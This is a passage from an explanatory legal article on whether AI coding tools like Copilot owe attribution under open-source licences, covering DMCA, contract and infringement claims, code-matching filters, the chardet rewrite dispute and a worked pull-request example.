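The Software Freedom Conservancy, Karen Sandler's organisation, won on a similar point against the television maker Vizio. It had bought Vizio televisions that ran Linux and other programs under the GPL and a related licence. In 2021 it sued for the source code in a California state court, as a customer rather than a copyright owner. Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced the claim. In 2022 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, because copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code and the Conservancy was enforcing an additional promise to provide it.

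In December 2023 the state judge refused to end the case early and let the Conservancy argue that the licences were meant to benefit people who receive the software, as well as its authors. In December 2025 the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, holding that the licences did not require it to let owners reinstall modified software with the television's features still working. That left the main question, whether Vizio owes its customers the source code, for a trial then set for 2026.

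These rulings don't bind Tigar, and a duty to hand over source code is further from copyright than a duty to credit the author whenever someone copies the code. But the rulings support the view that an open-source licence can create duties of its own. If other judges agree that recipients can enforce the GPL, a company that gets GPL code from Copilot without the notice might have a claim, though it would have to explain what it lost.

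*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) is the companies' best reply. The lyrics website Genius claimed that Google had broken its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy without permission is much the same as copyright. The Doe programmers should keep their claim about missing credit rather than copying, since a contract claim over training would face the same objection.

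### What could the programmers win?

The programmers would have to put a dollar value on a missing credit for free code, since punitive damages and a share of the companies' profits are ruled out. The judge in *Artifex* had an easier task because Artifex sold commercial licences to customers who didn't want to follow the GPL, and the price of a licence could be used to measure its loss. Programmers who have never sold a licence can't measure their loss this way.

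Lost work or donations could count towards damages, but the programmer would need evidence that a particular client would have made contact if Copilot had shown the programmer's name. Without that evidence, a court might award nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the breach.

The class action is important because each programmer's losses are small, but it would also be difficult. The proposed class covers people who used many different licences, and a judge would have to find that their claims have enough in common. Some questions are shared, such as whether Copilot's output can breach the MIT License, but whether Copilot ever reproduced a particular person's code would have to be decided for each person.

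An order to change Copilot would be worth much more to the programmers than token damages. Courts can order people to keep a contractual promise when money is a poor substitute, as it seems to be for lost credit. But a judge would hesitate to order GitHub to attach the right licence to every suggestion without evidence that GitHub can identify the source. An order to block long matches with the programmers' own files would be easier to write and enforce.

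### Would an infringement suit do better?

The DMCA ruling doesn't stop anyone from suing over generated code for ordinary copyright infringement. A programmer who did so would not have to show that anybody removed a notice or accepted a licence, but would face other difficulties.

**Registration.** An author can register a work after finding the copying and then sue, but usually can't get statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before registration. The author can then recover only actual losses and any profits the infringer made from the copying, which are hard to prove for a few lines of free code. Software also changes constantly, and registering one version doesn't cover material added later. Authors of foreign works can sue without registering, but the limits on statutory damages and fees still apply to them.

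**Copying.** A plaintiff without direct evidence has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in a way that suggests copying. Access is easy to show here, because the companies trained Copilot on public GitHub code. But in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that strong proof of access doesn't reduce the similarity a plaintiff must show. A long match that includes the author's odd comments or mistakes would be good evidence, unlike a short, predictable one.

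The companies would probably add that the person who typed the prompt did the copying, as Anthropic argues about song lyrics in *Concord*. This argument seems weaker for Copilot's ordinary suggestions, because a user who types a function name hasn't asked for anyone's code in particular. It is stronger when an author pastes in 22 lines of a file to see how Copilot continues it. The companies might even say that the author authorised that copy, but the Eighth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), where a copyright owner had sent an investigator to a photo lab to see whether it would copy protected pictures.

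**Protected expression.** Copyright covers how a programmer expresses an idea, but not the idea, the method or anything that efficiency requires. Judges often filter out those parts of a program first and compare only what remains. Little would remain of `drop_blank_rows`, because Python offers only a few sensible ways to keep the rows that contain something, and Ana can't own one of them just because she used it first. A long function with unusual structure and comments, like the one Doe 1 describes, has a better chance of protection.

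Copying even a short piece of code can infringe copyright. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed copyright by putting a nine-line function called `rangeCheck` into Android. The function checks that a request to a list stays within the list's limits, which takes little creativity to write. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding in 2014. But the two companies had agreed on zero damages for it, so programmers who prove that a short function was copied may still recover little or no money.

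A copyright owner has three years to sue for infringement. The programmers published their tests in June 2023, so a new suit over the suggestions in those tests would probably be too late, although each new copy can start a new three-year period. They could instead ask Tigar to let them add an infringement claim to the existing case, but he might reasonably ask why they had waited four years.

### Fair use

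Fair use would be the companies' main defence to an infringement suit. A court considers the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

By early December 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. In June 2025, two San Francisco judges ruled for developers on training, Alsup in the books case *Bartz v. Anthropic* (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, 2025) and Chhabria in *Kadrey*. Chhabria found Meta's use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, decided against the developer on September 29, 2026. It upheld a judgment that Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries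 of legal points, to develop a rival search tool (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). As of mid-November, Stein had yet to rule in the New York cases against OpenAI. In *Concord*, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence at the October 21 hearing (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but was more critical later that month.

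The dispute in New York shows what programmers would have to argue. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the publishers there, told Stein that training is not transformative and that it harms an existing market for training licences. Most open-source authors would struggle to show that harm, because they let people use their code for free. An author who sells commercial licences alongside the GPL would have better evidence. The companies would also cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java code was fair use and stressed how functional that code was. The Copyright Alliance argues that the decision doesn't fit AI training.

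A ruling that training is fair use would not automatically excuse the output. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic itself argues that a court must judge training separately from what Claude produces. If Copilot gives a stranger 200 distinctive lines that do the same job as the original, it is hard to see how that copy is transformative. An author whose code Copilot reproduces at length in ordinary use should therefore sue mainly over the output and treat training as a secondary claim.

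### Comparing the three routes

An infringement claim is now probably the best option for an author who registered a substantial and distinctive program in time. It has the clearest legal basis and doesn't depend on how the notice disappeared. A contract claim suits an author who mainly wants credit, but it may bring in very little money. The DMCA still offers the largest awards to people who never registered, provided they can prove that the notice was actually removed.

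| Route | What the programmer must prove | Main defence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1202(b) of the DMCA | Someone removed CMI from an existing copy, and the defendant had the required state of mind | The model wrote text that never had CMI | $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, or an injunction |
| Breach of an open-source licence | The defendant accepted the licence and supplied a covered copy without the notice | No contract existed, or copyright law displaces the claim | Proven loss or a token sum, and perhaps an order to comply |
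| Copyright infringement | The programmer owns a registered work, and the defendant copied protected expression from it | Fair use, or the code is too short or functional to protect | Actual loss and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages if the owner registered in time; an injunction |

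## What happens to attribution when AI tools write code?

In the Ninth Circuit, the maker of a coding tool doesn't violate Section 1202(b) just because the tool suggests someone's code without their name. But people who copy that code may still need to follow its licence, and may not know it has one. In practice, authors will get credit only if the tool matches the suggestion to their code and someone acts on the match.

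### Who has to give credit?

Suppose Copilot suggests 200 distinctive lines from a GPL program. A developer accepts them, and the developer's employer ships them in a product.

GitHub, which makes the tool, gained the most from the ruling. The licence might still require GitHub to include the author's notice, and one of the two contract claims before Judge Tigar concerns that requirement. The author could also sue GitHub for infringement.

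The developer made a copy by accepting the suggestion. Infringement doesn't require knowledge, so believing the lines were new is no defence. The author would usually sue the employer, which has more money and is normally responsible for what its staff do at work. A freelancer faces more legal risk, and may also have promised the client that the code infringes nobody's rights.

The company has the most at stake because it distributes the code, which triggers the GPL's duties to include notices and offer the source. If nobody there saw the licence, the company can argue that it never agreed to a contract. But then it also had no permission to copy the code, which strengthens the infringement claim.

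The ruling doesn't protect the developer or the company from either claim, because neither depends on the words "remove or alter". The company could itself violate Section 1202(b) if a developer finds the original file, pastes in more of it and deletes the header, because that removes copyright management information from an existing copy, whatever Copilot did earlier.

### Copilot's filter and code references

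Copilot users can block suggestions that match public code, or allow them and see where the matching code appears. GitHub's documentation calls the second option code referencing. Both options check about 150 characters against an index of GitHub's public repositories. The original filter ignored spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

With code referencing on, a developer who accepts a suggestion that matches public code gets a log entry that links to each matching file and names its licence, if GitHub found one. In a chat, the link appears with the answer. When Copilot's cloud agent writes the code, the link goes into the agent's session log. People who use an agent to avoid writing code line by line may not read that log closely.

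Blocking prevents the copy, and referencing gives the developer the information needed to add a notice by hand, but neither option puts the author's name in the new file.

GitHub lists several gaps in code referencing. The feature checks inline suggestions only if the developer accepts them unchanged, so renaming a variable takes the code outside the check. It doesn't search private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the feature can miss new code and code that its author deleted before the last refresh. According to GitHub's instructions for finding matches, some Copilot products don't support blocking matching suggestions and show references instead.

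The length threshold also excludes short code. Ana Example's whole function has about 50 characters, not counting spaces, so an exact copy of it in a stranger's file would normally trigger neither feature.

A match also shows where code appears, which may not be where it started. In 2022 GitHub planned to let users sort matches by the date of the code as well as by licence. The sample log entries in its current instructions give a licence and a link, but no date for the matching code. A developer who wants to credit the right person may have to search the histories of several projects.

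### Indemnities and other tools

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any settlement or judgment. The promise applied only if customers used the built-in safeguards and did not try to generate infringing material. In early 2024 GitHub listed "IP indemnity", a promise to cover a customer's legal costs, as a feature of Copilot Business. Its terms around that time excluded customers who had not set the matching filter to block. Customers have reason to check their own contracts, because these terms change and an administrator can lose the protection by changing one setting.

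Microsoft's indemnity covered copyright claims, so a claim for breach of an open-source licence might fall outside it. Microsoft also can't give permission to use code on behalf of a programmer it has no agreement with. If a court orders the customer to stop shipping the code, the customer still has to replace it.

Amazon's coding assistant, launched in 2022 as CodeWhisperer and later absorbed into Amazon Q Developer, has a similar reference tracker. It was designed to flag suggestions that resemble the tool's open-source training data, which makes it better suited to finding code the model may have memorised. GitHub searches an index of public repositories instead, so it can find matches with code the model never saw.

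Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has promised since January 2024 to defend its commercial customers against copyright claims over Claude's output. Its terms at the time excluded claims arising from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other material. Those exclusions matter for code because programmers nearly always edit what a tool writes and combine it with other code.

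Smaller toolmakers can use GitHub's matching service instead of building their own. When GitHub made code referencing generally available, it also offered the search to makers of other AI tools through Microsoft's Azure service.

### Can a model name the right licence?

Attribution would be simpler if models could provide the source of their code. In 2024, Weiwei Xu and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called LiCoEval, in *A First Look at License Compliance Capability of LLMs in Code Generation*. They first worked out how similar two pieces of code must be to rule out independent creation. They then tested 14 models, checking how often the output was that similar to existing open-source code and whether the model gave the correct licence.

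Even the best models produced code strikingly similar to existing code in 0.88% to 2.01% of their output. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, and they did worst on copyleft code, perhaps because permissive licences are so common that the answer "MIT" is often right. The models were completing functions that already existed in open-source projects, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied code.

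The 2025 follow-ups mostly examined whether a search could find the code's source. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) examined 243 snippets from Bing Copilot, a search assistant unrelated to GitHub's tool, and 194 from Google's Gemini. About 66% of Bing's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant to the code. A relevant link can still lead to a page that only discusses the same problem, so even Bing's figure overstates how often a user could find the author to credit.

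*CodeGenLink* (2025) describes an add-on for Copilot that tries to close this gap:

1. The user asks Copilot for some code.
2. The add-on has a language model search the web for pages with similar code.
3. It compares the code on those pages with the generated code and discards poor matches.
4. It shows the remaining links and any licence it can find.

This works even when the training data is secret, which is its main advantage over LiCoEval's method. But it can find only a likely origin, since the model may have learned the code from a different copy.

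The models LiCoEval tested are now at least two years old, and comparable figures for current models are hard to find. When the law blog TechnoLlama asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its coding abilities, the answer included a warning that the model "can't always tell" whether its code resembles code from its training (*Recreating Adobe*, 2026). A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with LiCoEval's results.

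Developers can also try to avoid the problem by choosing their training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the BigCode project reduced more than 102 terabytes of raw code to 6.4 terabytes under permissive licences. The survey also notes that automated licence detection produces both false positives and false negatives, and that near-identical code can exist under different licences. Even a perfect filter would remove only share-alike duties and leave attribution duties in place.

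### Do short snippets need credit?

Many programmers think short generated snippets seldom need attribution, and they are mostly right. OpenAI argued in an early filing, reposted by HackerNoon, that copyright may not protect copied code that is unoriginal or standard. The MIT License's notice requirement probably doesn't apply to a few such lines either.

A match can mean very little. In one sample log entry published by GitHub, the matching code is FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. The entry links to one file under version 3 of the GPL and another with no licence that GitHub could identify. Many students have written nearly the same loop, so it would be silly to treat a product as GPL software because it contains one.

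But length is only a rough guide, as the nine-line `rangeCheck` function in *Oracle v. Google* showed. An agent could also take many pieces from one library during a long task, each too short to trigger a match. The fair comparison would then be between the finished program and the library, and few checks on individual suggestions would catch the resemblance.

### How open-source groups have responded

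Duane O'Brien runs the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. He stressed to Vaughan-Nichols that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on whether the companies had honoured the licences, and said that "anyone who builds on that work, including companies building AI tools, should honor them". It is hard to dispute that authors expect this, but whether the law requires it also depends on fair use and how much code a licence covers.

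Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy also read the decision narrowly, as being about whether anyone had removed copyright information. In 2022, her group had urged projects to leave GitHub, partly because of Copilot. Both she and O'Brien care mainly about the licences, so neither needs the DMCA claim to succeed.

Projects have meanwhile had to decide whether to accept AI-written code. The Linux kernel does, under rules that arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Contributors must disclose their use of AI tools. They must also review the code and sign a statement that they have the right to submit it, and an AI agent may not sign for them (Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*).

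These rules make clear who is responsible, but they don't give contributors a new way to check whether AI-generated code matches someone else's. The kernel requires code compatible with its GPL version 2-only license, so even a passage from a program licensed only under version 3 could create a licensing problem. The "Assisted-by" disclosure line names the AI tool but not the programmer whose code the tool may have reproduced.

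Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer Macs, bans all AI-written contributions. The first reason given in its policy, as reposted in *Asahi Linux says NO! to AI Slop*, is that companies trained AI models on copyrighted material without permission. On its policy page, Asahi Linux also objects to the energy, water and hardware that the models consume.

In November 2026, Asahi Linux announced that it was moving its own code from the MIT License to the GPL. According to *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (EditorDavid, 2026), the project said others had copied unfinished code without attribution, or had rewritten it with a language model to hide its origin. The project also said that the MIT License "explicitly allows this". That is too pessimistic, because the licence permits commercial copying but still requires the copyright notice on any substantial portion.

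The GPL will help Asahi against a company that openly builds a closed product on its code, but it will do less about disguised rewrites. A rewrite that keeps enough of the original to infringe already breaks the MIT License if it leaves out the notice, and the GPL won't apply to a rewrite that keeps less. The change also has a drawback for honest users, since OpenBSD relies on Asahi's startup software and prefers permissive licences. *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (Borisov, 2026) reported in mid-November that the move was still under way. Anyone who already has the older code can keep using it under the MIT License.

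Another response is to write a licence that forbids AI training. Such a licence wouldn't count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use. It would also have no effect on an AI developer whose training is fair use. Anna Tumadóttir's *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) describes the same problem at Creative Commons, which publishes popular licences for text and images. She worries that people who can't set conditions on training will stop sharing openly. Creative Commons is developing CC Signals, a way for people to state what they expect from AI developers, including credit. So far these signals are mainly requests, and AI developers may face no penalty for ignoring them.

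### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 chardet, a small Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, became the test case for whether AI can free a program from its licence. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a weaker version of the GPL that lets closed-source programs use a library but requires changes to the library itself to stay open. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it for over a decade, wanted a permissive licence so that chardet could join Python's standard library. He wrote in 2021 that he could not change the licence because the original code was under the LGPL.

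Blanchard then used Claude to write a new version, chardet 7.0.0, and released it under the MIT License. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do so. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Pilgrim argued the new version was not a "clean room" rewrite, because the maintainers had seen plenty of the old code. In a clean room rewrite, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description.

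Blanchard answered that a clean room is only one way to show independence. He said he had started with an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He also ran JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, which found an average similarity of 0.04% with the old version, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*.

That figure is good evidence against line-by-line copying, but it doesn't settle whether the new code derives from the old. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score very low, yet most people would still say it derived from the original. He adds that Claude's training data surely included earlier versions, and that Claude consulted the old source at one point, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed.

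Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, noting that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material that survived from the old code (quoted in Willison, 2026). His view seems better supported by the evidence. Someone who has seen a program can copy it, but not everything they write afterwards is a derivative work. According to release notes cited by a reader commenting on Corbet's article, the new version is also 30 times faster and raises accuracy on the project's own tests from 88.2% to 98.1%.

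ShiftMag argues that Blanchard's real mistake was publishing the rewrite under the old name, in the old repository. That is a fair criticism of his manners and perhaps his judgement, but a new name wouldn't have changed whether the code was derivative. Pilgrim doesn't seem to have sued, so no court has had to decide whether it was.

Developers have since tried similar methods on commercial software. In October 2026 Brandon Thomas released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, written with Claude Opus 5.5. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) goes too far in presenting this as the end of copyright for all software, because copyright never stopped people from writing a different program that does the same job. AI has made writing one cheaper. TechnoLlama cautions that nobody outside the project yet knows whether its clean-room claim would stand up to scrutiny.

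### A 40-line match in a pull request

Suppose a company sells a closed-source accounting program. One of its developers accepts a 40-line function from Copilot and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. At 35 characters a line, the function has about 1,400 characters, far above Copilot's threshold. An invented log entry might read:

```
Similar code at [Ln 12, Col 1]
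License: GPL-3.0, File: ledgerkit/reconcile.py
```

If the developer edited the function first or never opened the log, the company needs a second check. Some companies run a snippet scanner on every pull request. It turns short, overlapping runs of code into numerical fingerprints and looks them up in a database of open-source files. Editing one line changes only nearby fingerprints, so the rest of the function still matches.

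The reviewer should then find out who wrote the code first. If LedgerKit copied the function from an older project under the MIT License, the company can keep it by adding that project's notice, which takes a few minutes. If the function is the obvious way to do a standard task, the company may not need a licence to use it.

If neither is true and the 40 lines are distinctive GPL code, the company has not yet violated the GPL, because version 3 allows private copies and the product hasn't shipped. It has several choices. The costs below are illustrative, based on hourly rates of $100 for a developer and $600 for a lawyer.

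| Choice | Rough cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use a permissively licensed library instead | 4 developer hours, $400 | The company must include that library's notice |
| Have a developer who hasn't seen the function write a new one from a description | 16 developer hours, $1,600 | It delays the release |
| Ask an AI tool to rewrite the 40 lines | 1 developer hour, $100 | The result may still derive from the original |
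| Buy a separate licence from LedgerKit's owners | 5 lawyer hours, $3,000, plus the fee | Every owner of the code must agree |
| Release the whole program under the GPL | Little at first | Customers may share the program freely, and competitors can build on it |
| Keep the function and rely on fair use or lack of protection | 10 lawyer hours, $6,000 | The company may lose in court and have to replace the code anyway |

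For 40 lines, a library or a fresh rewrite is nearly always the sensible choice. An AI rewrite takes the least work, but it raises a worse version of the chardet problem because the tool would work directly from the protected function. If the company used the program only on its own computers and never passed it on, it could keep the function without releasing anything.

The same match is much more expensive to fix after release. The company would have to send customers a new version, and LedgerKit's owners could sue over the copies already shipped. Under version 3 of the GPL, a company that commits a first offence regains its rights if it fixes the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice. If the company had seen the log entry and shipped the code anyway, the entry would help the owners prove wilful infringement and seek a larger award.
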